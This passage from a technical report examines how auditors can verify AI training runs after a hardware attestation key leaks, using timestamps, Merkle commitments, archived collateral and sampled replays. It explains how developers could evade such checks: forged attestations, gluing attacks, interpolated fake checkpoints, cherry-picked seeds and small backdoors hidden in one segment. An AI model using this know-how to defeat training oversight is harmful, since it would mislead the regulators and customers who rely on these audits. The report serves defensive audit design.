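If the hosting company was honest and kept everyone away from the hardware, and the same key signed all three reports, the key could have leaked at any time from 1 June 2025.

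| Rule | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voiding | Void | Void | Void |
| Dating | Accept | Accept by the revocation date, undecided by the invalidity date | Undecided |
| Weighing | Almost full weight | Reduced weight | Little weight |

Voiding run A's attestation throws away good evidence. Only the hosting company could have had the key in March, so nobody else could have forged a report that already existed then.

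Run B falls in the doubtful period. A check against the revocation date alone would pass it, although the manufacturer believes the key was compromised a month before the run ended. A check against the invalidity date of 1 August, the earliest suspected date of a leak, isn't fully safe either. It would pass a report timestamped in July, when the developer already had the server and could have extracted the key. The auditor should instead use 1 June, the earliest date on which a leak was possible.

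Run C may be genuine. If it ended in April, it took place under the same good conditions as run A. But the only evidence that it ended in April is the developer's word, and anyone who had the key in May 2026 could have produced the same report.

Suppose the server also had an isolation flaw throughout 2025. The timestamp on run A is no longer enough, because it can't rule out tampering in March. The auditor still has some reassurance about run A, because the hosting company ran the host software then and the developer would have needed its help to exploit the flaw. Run B lacks that protection because the developer ran the host software itself from June.

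### Weighing the evidence

The weighing rule needs a way to express "reduced weight". In discussing where to run attested audits, Imamura identifies the two main considerations, which are physical access to the machine and an incentive to cheat. After TEE.fail, it is undesirable for the same party to have both, even though the formal threat model allows it. Imamura recommends a neutral host, such as a suitable cloud company, which has no reason to forge results for the developer or steal the developer's code.

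Bayes' rule shows how access and motive combine. It gives the probability that the developer's account is false, once the auditor has seen a passing attestation:

```
               q · a · w
q' =  --------------------------
        q · a · w  +  (1 − q)
```

Here *q* is the auditor's estimate, before seeing the attestation, of the chance that the account is false. The chance that the developer had a way to obtain a false report is *a*, and *w* is the chance that a developer with a false account would use such a method if it had one. The formula assumes that an honest run always produces a passing attestation.

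The attestation multiplies the odds in the developer's favour by 1/(*a* · *w*). This factor is very large if forging is nearly impossible, but it falls to 1 if every dishonest developer could and would forge a report, which makes the attestation worthless as evidence.

The inputs in this table are illustrative guesses, not measurements:

| Who holds the server | Motive to cheat | *q* | *a* | *w* | Factor | *q'* |
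|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent host | Weak | 5% | 0.01 | 0.2 | 500 | 0.01% |
| Independent host | Strong | 20% | 0.01 | 0.8 | 125 | 0.2% |
| Developer | Weak | 5% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 0.9% |
| Developer | Strong | 20% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 15% |

Motive affects the result in two ways, by making a false account more likely and by making a dishonest developer more willing to forge a report. With these inputs, though, access changes the factor far more than motive does. Moving the server from an independent host to the developer divides the factor by 90, while a stronger motive divides it by four.

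In the last row, the attestation lowers the auditor's suspicion only from 20% to 15%, so an auditor who was already worried about this developer should still be worried.

The rough conclusions hold even when the guesses change a lot. In the last row, varying *a* from 0.5 to 1 moves the result only between 9% and 17%. With an independent host and a strong motive, varying *a* from 0.001 to 0.05 never takes the result above 1%. An auditor can therefore defend the difference between these two cases without defending any exact figure. A developer could still dispute every number, since nobody knows the right ones, and a regulator may well prefer a fixed rule that everybody can predict.

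A timestamp enters the calculation by lowering *a*, since a forger must have had the key by the stamped date. Take the developer with a strong motive and apply the formula to the three runs:

| Run | *a* | Reason for the guess | *q'* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | An independent company held the server | 0.2% |
| B | 0.3 | The developer held the server, but TEE.fail wasn't public yet | 6% |
| C | 0.9 | The developer could have forged the report after TEE.fail | 15% |

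The figure for run C may be too low. If nine out of ten honest developers routinely timestamped their reports, a missing timestamp would itself be suspicious. An honest run would then produce a report without a timestamp only 10% of the time, so the term (1 − *q*) in the formula becomes 0.1 · (1 − *q*). Assuming that anyone who forges the report does so afterwards, *q'* rises to 64%, and the auditor would be more suspicious after seeing the report than before. At present an auditor can't draw that conclusion, because developers have no established practice of timestamping training attestations.

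Several attestations from the same server aren't independent evidence, because someone who has extracted the key can sign ten false reports about as easily as one. If one report would multiply the odds by 5.6, ten reports don't multiply them by 5.6 ten times. Reports from different servers under the same developer have a similar weakness, because a developer willing to extract one key would probably be willing to extract another. The auditor gains more from evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's hardware.

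## Which claims can be checked again, and what must have been stored?

Repeating the training on somebody else's machines gives the auditor evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's hardware. But a rerun can test only part of what a training attestation is used to show. The core claim is that *W* = Train(*D*, *A*, *T*), meaning that these weights follow from this data, architecture and configuration. This is a computational claim, which anyone with the files can test at any time on any sound computer. People also use the attestation to support historical claims, such as the date of the run. A rerun can't test those, because it would give the same weights whether they are true or false. Akkus (2026) similarly distinguishes properties of an asset, many of which are easy to reproduce, from properties of the computation that produced it.

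Here is an invented case for each kind of claim:

| Claim | Kind | Case |
|---|---|---|
| These weights follow from this data and code | Computational | An auditor repeats the run and gets the same weights |
| The run ended on a given date | Historical | A rule covers models trained after 1 August, and the developer gives 20 July as the end date |
| The run took place on a given machine | Historical | A hospital allows training on its records only in its own data centre |
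| There was no other run | Historical | A developer trains twenty models and shows the regulator the one with the best safety score |
| No other data went in beforehand | Mostly historical | The run started from weights already trained on pirated books |
| The data stayed secret | Historical | Somebody copied patient records out of the enclave's memory during the run |

A successful rerun shows that the stated data, code and settings produce these weights, though the developer may have obtained them in some other way. For most purposes this hardly matters, because if those inputs fully determine the weights, other data can have affected the weights only through the developer's choice of inputs.

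Because of that exception, the claim about earlier data is only partly computational. If the starting weights came from a random number generator, an auditor who knows the seed can regenerate them and rule out earlier training. If the run started from an existing model, the auditor also needs that model's records, and so on back to a random start. Even then, the developer may have picked the learning rate in experiments on the forbidden data, or used a model trained on that data to filter the training text.

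Imamura's advice for software audits also applies to the claim about other runs. The relying party should prescribe the configuration it wants instead of accepting whatever certificates the developer presents. A regulator of training runs could ask for the settings and the seed in advance. It might do better to choose the seed itself, since a developer could otherwise try twenty seeds in private and register the one with the best result.

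Nothing can restore secrecy after a leak, and a rerun puts one more copy of the data on the auditor's machines.

### What has to survive

An auditor needs some records to judge the old attestation and others to repeat the run. The records needed to repeat the run make up the training transcript.

| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The quote or report, with the list of digests behind its report-data field | The hardware signed only a single digest of the list |
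| The event log | It explains the register values in the quote |
| The collateral in force at the time | It shows what verdict the quote would have received then |
| The training data after filtering and tokenizing, in the order used | A different order generally gives different weights |
| The starting weights, or the seed behind them | The rerun has to begin from the same place |
| All other random seeds | They control shuffling and any random steps in training |
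| Settings, including how the work was split among GPUs | They determine each update to the weights |
| The compiled software and drivers | A version name may not identify one exact build |
| Checkpoints, which are saved states of the run | They let the auditor start partway through |
| A log of restarts | It shows which saved state each restart used |

The event log covers software that a protected virtual machine loads after startup. Linux can hash each file as a program opens it, write the file's path and hash to a log, and fold each entry into a protected register:

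```
r_new = h( r_old, entry )
```

The quote contains only the final value of *r*. An auditor who has the log can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody removed or changed an entry. Without the log, an auditor can't tell from the value what was logged. Imamura mentions that verifiers can use such logs to reject library versions with severe vulnerabilities. If the log is stored, they can do this years later. For example, if a dangerous bug is found in a PyTorch release in 2028, an auditor can search a 2026 log for that release's hash.

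Restarts are frequent in large runs. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on checkpointing, cites the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which used 16,000 GPUs for 54 days and had a failure every 2.8 hours, or roughly 460 in total. After each failure, training resumes from a saved state and repeats the work done since that state was saved. If the data loader skipped or repeated a batch at any of those points, an auditor who reruns the training in the planned order will end up with different weights.

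The developer may be legally required to delete some data, for example because a licence expires or a person demands the deletion of their records. A full rerun is then impossible, however good the other records are.

### Archived collateral

According to Automata, a blockchain company, the collateral for an Intel quote includes the platform's PCK certificate, the certificates above it, TCB Info and the quoting enclave's identity data. The revocation lists belong with them.

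PCK certificates, like old TCB Info, can become unavailable. Intel's service returns an error for a PCK certificate if the requested patch level is now below the minimum it supports. For some multi-processor servers, Intel discards the platform's root keys as soon as it has derived a PCK, so it can't produce the certificate again unless the owner resubmits the platform's registration data. A developer should therefore save the certificate as well as the TCB Info.

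TCB Info also expires quickly. The sample file in Intel's documentation was issued on 13 April 2022 and lists its next update as 13 May, so a training run of several weeks can span two issues. An auditor who repeats the original check in 2028 has to set the verifier to the original date, or it may reject the file as expired.

*Golden source of TEE collateral*, a thread on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, reports that Intel removed TCB Info entries from its service without warning around 19 September, apparently in 2024. Without those entries, users could no longer verify some existing platforms or confirm that earlier attestations should have passed.

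No independent mirror of Intel's files existed when Downfall became public in August 2023, but a partial one exists now. Automata's *Onchain PCCS* describes a store of Intel collateral in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The contract for TCB Info checks Intel's signature on each file, and Automata says the contract rejects files in certain cases, such as when a file has expired or is older than the one already stored.

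Those refusals protect users from outdated rules, but they also prevent anyone from filling a gap in the archive later. Anyone can add files to the original contracts, but these never return to an older edition, so TCB-R 20 replaces TCB-R 19. Automata has since added contracts that each hold one edition, though users have to request additions through its dashboard. Its documentation lists these contracts for editions 18, 19 and 20. The store may still have TCB-R 19 data that Intel no longer supplies, if somebody added the file for the right processor in time. When Intel corrects a file within an edition, the new version presumably replaces the old one, which then survives only in the blockchain's history.

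The simplest archive is a folder that the developer fills on the day the run ends. Intel signed the files, so an auditor can accept copies from anyone. The auditor should still check the issue dates, because a developer could hand over an older, more lenient file instead of the newer one.

### Committing to the transcript

A developer who keeps the transcript could also edit it before an audit. To rule that out, the developer can publish a commitment, a short digest that fixes the contents without revealing them. A Merkle tree, the same pairing of hashes that lets one timestamp cover many reports, also lets the auditor check any single file against the published digest. For four checkpoints, *C1* to *C4*, it looks like this:

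```
a = h(C1)    b = h(C2)    c = h(C3)    d = h(C4)
     e = h(a, b)               f = h(c, d)
                root = h(e, f)
```

The developer publishes only the root. If the auditor later asks for *C3*, the developer hands over *C3* together with *d* and *e*. The auditor computes *c* from the file, *f* from *c* and *d*, and the root from *e* and *f*. If the result matches the published root, this is the file the developer committed to, because changing one bit of *C3* would change *c*, *f* and the root.

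The auditor didn't need the other three checkpoints. Even with a billion training documents, the proof for one document would need only about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. The proof also shows the file's position in the tree. If the leaves follow the order of training, the root fixes that order, unlike the order-independent digest of Chantasantitam and colleagues.

A plain digest can be used to confirm a guess about the training data. Anyone who suspects that a developer used a particular public dataset could build the same tree and compare the roots. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026), a system for attested training by several data owners, avoids this by combining the root with a random number called a salt, which must then be stored too.

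### Who made the commitment?

A commitment prevents later changes to the files, but the files can already be false when they are committed. Someone who can forge a quote can also invent the record behind it, using random files as checkpoints and computing a correct Merkle root over them. A root computed during a real run is no more trustworthy if the host had broken the enclave's isolation and controlled what the enclave hashed.

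Publishing the root in an independent public log helps with some of these problems. Like a trusted timestamp, the log entry rules out forgery with a key stolen later. It also prevents the developer from swapping in a cleaner dataset when audited, or from secretly giving a regulator and a customer different roots.

But the log's operator never sees the files and would accept a root computed over random numbers. The entry doesn't show that a run took place, which machine it used, or whether there were other runs. It doesn't preserve the files either. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) says more generally that transparency doesn't ensure security, although outside scrutiny can reveal problems sooner.

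A training record is harder to forge if the developer publishes digests of the data, code and seeds before the run, and of each checkpoint within an hour of saving it. A forger then has to fabricate the record in real time. The log would still accept digests of random files, but those files would fail an audit in which someone picked a checkpoint, repeated the training up to the next one and compared the results. Neither the log entry nor the repeated calculation depends on the chip's signature, so both are still useful as evidence after a key leaks.

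Even a successful rerun can't show that the original training took place inside a TEE. A developer could train the model as claimed, but on unprotected machines, and forge the attestation. The rerun would succeed because the claim about the computation is true. The claim about the machine would still be false, and any promise that the data stayed secret might be false too.

### Systems that keep such records

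*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) records a model's lineage, meaning the datasets, earlier models and processing steps that led to it. A client program hashes every file that enters or leaves a step, then signs a record of the step with a key generated in a TEE. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a fine-tuned model back to its original data. The records go into an append-only transparency log built as a Merkle tree. In tests on fine-tuning language models, the system slowed training by less than 8%.

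Lineage gives the auditor some evidence about earlier data if the earlier steps also went through Atlas. But Spoczynski and colleagues assume hardware with no known vulnerabilities and leave out side-channel and physical attacks, so a hardware flaw undermines Atlas's signatures as it would any others. The chain of hashes may still help after a flaw is found. If a fine-tuning record signed by a sound machine includes the hash of an older record, the older record must have existed by the time of that signature, so nobody can have forged it with a key stolen later.

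Guo and colleagues try to limit what an attacker gains from a leak. Their system is for federated learning, in which several data owners, such as hospitals, train a model together without pooling their data. Each step runs in an "exclave", which protects code and data from changes but keeps no secrets in its memory. The signing key stays in a separate security processor, so the machine's operator can read everything in the exclave but cannot forge a record. This design would have prevented the AMD result from TEE.fail, where the researchers took signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine.

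Every step produces a signed record with hashes of its inputs, code and outputs. An auditor builds a graph of the whole run by linking records wherever one step's output matches another's input. If a hospital skips the step that adds noise for privacy, the graph has the wrong shape. In a test, made-up records for 100 participants and 1,000 rounds took up 162 MB, and a small virtual machine verified them and built the graph in 19 seconds. The system reduced the speed of real training runs by less than 12%.

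Guo and colleagues define a record as proof that the code turned the stated inputs into the stated outputs at least once. This is a computational claim about one step, with no date. If the chip behind one hospital's records is flawed, an auditor could recheck just that hospital's steps, provided somebody kept the inputs, since the records contain only hashes.

The full design needs firmware changes that only AMD can make. The prototype instead keeps its signing key in software on the main processor. The team concedes some risk that the key could leak through shared caches. They also assume that nobody physically extracts keys from the security processor, because of the cost and skill required. But Shen and Qin's attack on Milan processors needs no physical access, and the prototype's machines without GPUs used a Milan processor, the EPYC 7763v.

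A third design, proposed by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, is a ledger-based code transparency service for software that runs in TEEs. Software suppliers, chip makers and reviewers submit signed statements. The service checks each statement against a policy, adds it to the ledger and returns a receipt containing the ledger's signed Merkle root and the hashes that connect the statement to that root. Anyone can use the receipt to check when and where the statement entered the ledger, without contacting the service. A training developer could register transcript roots in the same way, and the prototype's capacity of 1,550 statements per second would be more than enough.

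Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues acknowledge that a registered statement can be a lie. They expect the permanent evidence to deter liars, because an audit of the ledger could expose them. Their service runs in SGX enclaves, so a hardware flaw could make it issue false receipts. Anyone with a copy of the ledger can replay it and find the inconsistency, and they suggest that separate organisations keep copies.

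The proposed escrow may be the most useful part for old training runs. The service can refuse a statement unless the files behind it are held in reputable storage outside the supplier's control. Without such a rule, a developer who fears an audit can discard the data.

### How much storage a transcript needs

The checkpoints take up most of the space. MLCommons, an industry group that runs computing benchmarks, gives a checkpoint size of 5.29 terabytes (TB) for a model with 405 billion parameters. Most of that is optimizer state, the running statistics that the training algorithm uses to calculate its next update. The weights alone would need only 0.81 TB at two bytes per parameter, but an auditor couldn't resume training exactly from them.

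Suppose a run lasts 54 days, like Llama 3 405B's, and the developer keeps one checkpoint an hour:

```
54 days × 24 hours  = 1,296 checkpoints
1,296 × 5.29 TB     = 6,856 TB, or about 6.9 petabytes (PB)
```

The total depends heavily on the interval. The last column uses MLCommons's figure of 15 TB for a trillion-parameter model and assumes, for simplicity, that its training also takes 54 days.

| Interval | Checkpoints | 405 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
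|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7,776 | 41 PB | 117 PB |
| 1 hour | 1,296 | 6.9 PB | 19 PB |
| 1 day | 54 | 286 TB | 810 TB |

The training data is small by comparison. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens, stored at four bytes per token, would take up 60 TB.

Writing the checkpoints needn't slow the run much. The Aurora supercomputer wrote a full Llama 3 405B checkpoint in under 10 seconds, according to *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*, an announcement from ALCF, which operates Aurora. At that speed, writing all 1,296 hourly checkpoints would take less than four hours.

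Hashing checkpoints takes more planning. Guo and colleagues measured 0.687 seconds per gigabyte on a small virtual machine. At that speed, one 5.29 TB checkpoint would take just over an hour, so the machine would gradually fall behind an hourly schedule. But in MLCommons's benchmark, 512 processes share the checkpoint. If each hashed its own part at the same speed, they would finish in about seven seconds, and a Merkle tree could combine the 512 results into one root.

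A developer could save space by publishing a digest every hour but keeping only one full checkpoint a day. The 1,296 digests, at 32 bytes each, would take up about 41 KB, and the daily checkpoints would take up 286 TB. To check hour 31, an auditor would load the checkpoint from hour 24, repeat seven hours of training on a comparable cluster, and compare digests. This works only if the repeated training matches the original bit for bit, because changing a single bit of a checkpoint gives a completely different digest.

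## Can an auditor replay an old run from its transcript?

An auditor can replay an old run exactly if the developer trained with software that fixes the order of every calculation. Few developers have done that. For other runs, the auditor can retrain parts of the run and judge whether the results are close enough to the stored checkpoints, but a developer who cheats carefully may still pass this check.

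Repeating the whole run is seldom practical. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs, lists three obstacles: the developer won't want to reveal its data and weights, the rerun costs as much as the original, and hardware adds small errors that differ each time. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out that a government auditing this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. They retrain only some segments of the run, each spanning the training between two stored checkpoints.

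### The procedure

Assume that the developer saved checkpoints and published a Merkle root over them when the run ended.

1. The auditor checks that the list of checkpoint digests produces the published root.
2. The auditor regenerates the starting weights from the recorded seed, and confirms that the last checkpoint contains the weights of the released model.
3. The auditor draws random numbers and uses them to choose segments.
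4. The developer supplies the starting checkpoint, data and settings for each chosen segment. The auditor hashes them and compares the digests with the commitments.
5. The auditor loads the starting checkpoint and repeats the training, with the recorded data order, random seeds and restarts.
6. The auditor compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The second step rules out a crude forgery, described by Choi and colleagues, in which the developer claims that the run started from its own final weights. The third step must follow the first, because a developer who knew in advance which segments would be chosen could train honestly in those and invent the rest.

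If the developer published no root, an auditor may be able to use a hash from another source. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes firmware that, at random moments, hashes the slice of the weights in a chip's memory. That slice depends on everything that happened earlier in the run, so even one such hash can help an auditor test a transcript years later.

### How much a random sample catches

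Suppose the auditor replays *k* segments and can recognise a false one when replaying it. The chance *P* of finding at least one false segment is:

```
a fraction f of a long run is false:    P = 1 − (1 − f)^k
one segment among N is false:           P = k / N
```

If 1% of a run's segments are false, an auditor who replays 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, however long the run is. If a run has 1,000 segments and only one is false, replaying 300 gives the auditor a 30% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require replaying 950.

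For a run with exactly 1,000 segments, the chances are:

| False segments | 10 replays | 100 replays | 300 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| 100 | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

(The table gives 97% where the formula gives 95%, because an auditor with only 1,000 segments to choose from never draws the same one twice.)

Replaying a small sample is enough to catch a developer who skipped much of the work. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) cites a scheme in which a developer who does 90% of the training honestly has only a 1% chance of faking the rest undetected. By the formula above, reducing the chance to 1% takes 44 replays.

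### Why one false segment can matter

Every replay starts from one of the developer's own checkpoints. If the developer slipped forbidden data into segment 400, only a replay of that segment fails, because honest training from the tainted checkpoint at the end of it reproduces all the later checkpoints.

A single segment, the training between two saved checkpoints, could contain a lot of tampering. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, cite evidence that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that outsiders could audit it, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. For most of the run, each segment covered more than 115,000 sequences of text.

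A false segment can also hide a whole run. Choi and colleagues describe a "gluing attack", in which the developer presents the first half of one run and the second half of another as a single history. Only the segment at the join is false, but the released model may have trained on anything before that point. The weights usually jump at the join, so an auditor should replay segments with unusually large changes as well as randomly chosen ones. This second check would miss a backdoor planted with a handful of documents, because it causes no such jump.

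A 30% chance of discovery may still deter a developer that has a lot to lose, but it is much less reassuring to a customer who wants to know whether this particular model has a backdoor.

### Why the same code gives different numbers

Even an honest segment can fail an exact comparison, because computers round, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. For example, a calculator that keeps three digits adds 100 and 0.4, gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

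Training a neural network involves many long sums. A GPU splits each sum among many small processing units and combines the partial results. The split depends on the chip's design, the number of GPUs in the cluster and the routine the software library picks, so two GPU models can get slightly different answers from identical code.

Donaghy and colleagues list further causes:

- Some compiled programs calculate *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding and others with two.
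- Apple's GPUs turn numbers extremely close to zero into zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default.
- Each platform has its own random number generator, so the same seed gives different "random" numbers.

Small differences between training runs grow because each update starts from the weights the last one produced. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type matched exactly, but runs on different types drifted further apart as training went on.

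Raising the precision reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes tests of a leading remedy that calculates in 32-bit precision. A100, L40S and H100 GPUs still computed different scores for the next word, though they mostly picked the same word.

Developers are moving to lower precision to save money. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) spread a language model across four GPUs instead of two and counted how many of its predicted tokens changed. The count was 18 times higher with 4-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers. Replaying future runs may therefore be harder than replaying today's, unless developers adopt methods that remove these differences.

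### Accepting a near match

The first replay schemes allowed for some error. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted a model's owner to be able to prove having done the training, for instance in a dispute with somebody who had stolen the model. The owner logs the weights at regular intervals, along with the data used in between. A verifier repeats a stretch of training and accepts it if:

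```
distance( replayed weights, logged weights ) < δ
```

The tolerance *δ* has to be larger than the hardware noise in an honest run but much smaller than the distance between two separately trained models. To save work, the verifier replays only the largest updates in each pass through the data, assuming that a forger needs large updates.

Attackers exploited both the tolerance and the choice of updates. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues. The forger draws a straight line from an invented starting point to the stolen weights and places fake checkpoints along it, each less than *δ* from the last. The forger then alters the training data so that training on it barely changes the weights. A replay from one fake checkpoint therefore ends almost where it began, close enough to the next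 checkpoint to pass.

Fang and colleagues found that this attack worked only against a lenient verifier, such as one that replayed 100 steps at a time and accepted a 10% difference. Checking shorter stretches defeated it. They then built attacks that worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation. They also showed that a verifier who checks only the largest updates lets the forger decide which ones get checked, so an auditor has good reason to choose updates at random. They think proving such a scheme secure will require a better theory of how noise affects training.

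Jia's team mainly worried about a thief who doesn't know the original random choices and wants to use less compute than an honest run would. A developer under audit knows everything about the run and may be willing to use more. Choi and colleagues addressed this harder problem, which they call proof of training data, and added two defences.

The first ties the random seed to the dataset:

```
s = h( h(d1), h(d2), ..., h(dn), r )
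```

Here *d1* to *dn* are the training documents and *r* is a number the developer picks. The seed *s* determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document gives a completely different seed, so a developer can't easily swap in a cleaner dataset later and claim it produced the same checkpoints. The developer has to compute the seed this way before training starts, so the method can't help verify an old run that didn't use it.

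The second defence does work on old runs. A model fits data it has just seen slightly better than data it hasn't, and the effect is strongest at the next checkpoint. An auditor can test for this by running the model on a small sample of each segment's data, without any retraining. With a 1% sample, the two defences together take 1.3% as much compute as the original training. On GPT-2, the memorization test detected glued runs, checkpoints made by interpolation, and segments that had left out some of the declared data. The team also found the effect in Pythia, a family of models that another organisation had already trained and published.

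The memorization test can't find undeclared additions, because the auditor doesn't have the added data. Retraining the affected segment revealed an addition of 5% from a different source, but the team says its methods would miss smaller additions and can't yet detect backdoors. Memorization also seemed weaker near the end of training, when updates become small.

Tolerances are still used where an exact match isn't possible. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary GPU do most of the work of privacy-preserving training while a TEE on the main processor recalculates randomly chosen steps. (*GOAT* (2020) is an earlier system of this kind.) Ge's team assumes an attacker will exploit the tolerance, so besides testing each checked step, the TEE keeps a running total of the discrepancies it has accepted and caps that total.

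In the experiments, forging fewer than 50 steps gained an attacker little or nothing. But those attackers wanted a more accurate model than the privacy rules allowed, so the result doesn't show that an attacker would need more than 50 forged steps to plant a backdoor.

### Making the match exact

An exact match leaves no tolerance in which to hide a small change. Srivastava and colleagues get one by recording how the original run rounded. They calculate in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most differences between GPUs because the differences first appear in the last digits. Two machines can still land on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If they were rounding to whole numbers, for example, the developer's GPU might get 2.4999 and round down to 2, while the auditor's gets 2.5001 and rounds up to 3. The developer's log shows that this value was rounded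 down, so the auditor rounds down too.

Copying every rounding direction would cause new errors. If the developer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both should round to 2, but an auditor who copied the developer's direction and rounded down would get 1. The developer therefore logs a direction only for values near a rounding boundary and marks the rest "ignore".

The method gave identical weights on all three types of GPU for both an image model with 23 million parameters and a fine-tuned GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

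The logs are the main obstacle. For GPT-2 they took up about 20 MB per step, or roughly 40 KB per token. At that rate, a run on 15 trillion tokens would need nearly 600 petabytes of logs, even for a model that small. Only 20 to 25 of the logged values per step made any difference to the auditor, but nobody can yet predict which ones will. If the developer didn't keep a log during the run, an auditor can't recreate one later.

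*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) avoids the logs by fixing the order of the calculations. Its software library, RepOps, lets the GPU compute different entries of a matrix product in parallel but always adds up the terms of each entry in the same order. With RepOps, training a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4, an older and smaller GPU. This version worked in 32-bit precision on one GPU at a time, so it couldn't replay a cluster's run.

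Both teams also explain how to settle an argument when a replay doesn't match. In Verde, it goes like this:

1. Each side submits digests of its checkpoints, and a referee finds the first one that differs.
2. Both sides repeat the training just before that point with more frequent checkpoints, until they have found the first step that differs.
3. They compare digests of every operation within that step.
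4. The referee recalculates the first operation on which they disagree.

A court could therefore decide the dispute without a training cluster. If each side keeps 20 checkpoints at every level, each repeats less than 6% of the run. With 100 checkpoints, each repeats about 1%, but storing them takes several terabytes for an eight-billion-parameter model. The search only works when two sides have done the same training and got different results, so an auditor who has replayed a sample can use it inside a segment that failed but not to find false segments elsewhere. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a developer who refuses to hand over a digest should fail the audit.

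### From one GPU to a cluster

OPEN-1B, from the company that built Verde, extended RepOps to a run on 48 H100 GPUs. The run took 80,957 steps and about a month. The developers published the data, the code, the checkpoints and a hash for every step, along with software for replaying any step on one machine.

That machine does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn. In simplified form:

```
for node in 1..6:
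    total = 0
    for gpu in 1..8:
        g = average gradient over this GPU's data
        total = total + g               # always in this order
    add total / 8 to the combined result    # same pairing as the cluster
update the weights with (combined result) / 6
hash the new state and compare with the published hash
```

The data order depends only on the seed and the list of data files, so the auditor's machine reads the same text in the same order as the cluster did. The original run restarted several times and repeated some steps after each restart, and the developers used the hashes to confirm that the repeated steps matched the originals. The auditor can also replay irregular events if they follow a rule. For example, the software skipped five updates each time the gradient became too large, which happened twice.

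Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each certify a few steps and together cover the whole run. That would close the gap left by sampling, but only if volunteers check every step. The developers saved full checkpoints only every 100 steps, so a volunteer may have to replay up to 99 steps before reaching the one they want to verify. At the original cluster's speed per GPU, replaying 100 steps would take a single H100 about a day and a half.

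All this made training much slower than in ordinary, well-optimised software, which ran the same design 5.2 to 6.8 times as fast. Partly for that reason, the developers trained OPEN-1B on only a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it scores worse on most benchmarks.

By November 2026, researchers had reduced the overhead of reproducible training for at least one number format. Rhyner and colleagues noticed that when a GPU multiplies 4-bit numbers, it usually has enough spare digits to add up the results without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't matter. Their system, CertiSum, checks whether each result avoided rounding and exactly recalculates those that didn't. Training with it gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips, though that comparison lasted only 200 steps and a real run has tens or hundreds of thousands. On AMD chips, the results were also identical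 however the team divided the work among the chips. On larger inputs, training took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than ordinary 4-bit training.

Developers can make a run repeatable with even less overhead if they expect the auditor to have identical hardware. According to Rhyner's survey of such systems, a deterministic mode in NVIDIA's Megatron Core training software adds only 2% overhead. It guarantees the same result when somebody repeats the run with the same configuration, but not with a different number of GPUs or another type of chip.

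Choi's seed defence doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the training data doesn't exist until the model generates it. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) presents a system for keeping such training bitwise consistent when the division of work among GPUs changes. Without such a system, an auditor could ask the developer to store the model's attempts with the rest of the transcript.

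An exact match doesn't rule out a fault in the training software. If a library secretly inserts a backdoor, a replay with the same library inserts it again and every hash matches. The auditor has to inspect the software separately, which is harder with RepOps because it is proprietary.

### Where to replay confidential data

A developer may refuse to send its data and weights to an auditor, or the law may forbid it. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The auditor could hold digests of the files beforehand, but the files themselves would never leave the cluster.

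The replay could also run in the developer's own data centre if the auditor's staff can supervise the hardware. Without that supervision, the developer could run a program that skips the training and displays the expected hash, which it already knows.

If neither side wants the other to control the machine, the replay can run in a patched TEE. The replay program reads the encrypted files, repeats the segment and reports only whether it matched. Because the replay happens now, the auditor can send a fresh nonce and require the newest security versions. A neutral host should run the machine, since the developer could attack a TEE in its own building as easily as before. If this hardware also turns out to be flawed, the auditor can repeat the replay on other hardware, as long as the transcript survives. The new attestation covers only the replay, so it can't restore claims about when or where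 the original run happened.

The choice of TEE affects how fast a replay runs and how closely it matches the original. Ge and colleagues found that privacy-preserving training of language models took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long entirely inside a CPU's TEE as on ordinary GPUs. GPUs that support TEEs are faster, but older GPUs such as the A100 don't. If the original run used A100s, a confidential replay has to use a different chip, which will normally give slightly different numbers.

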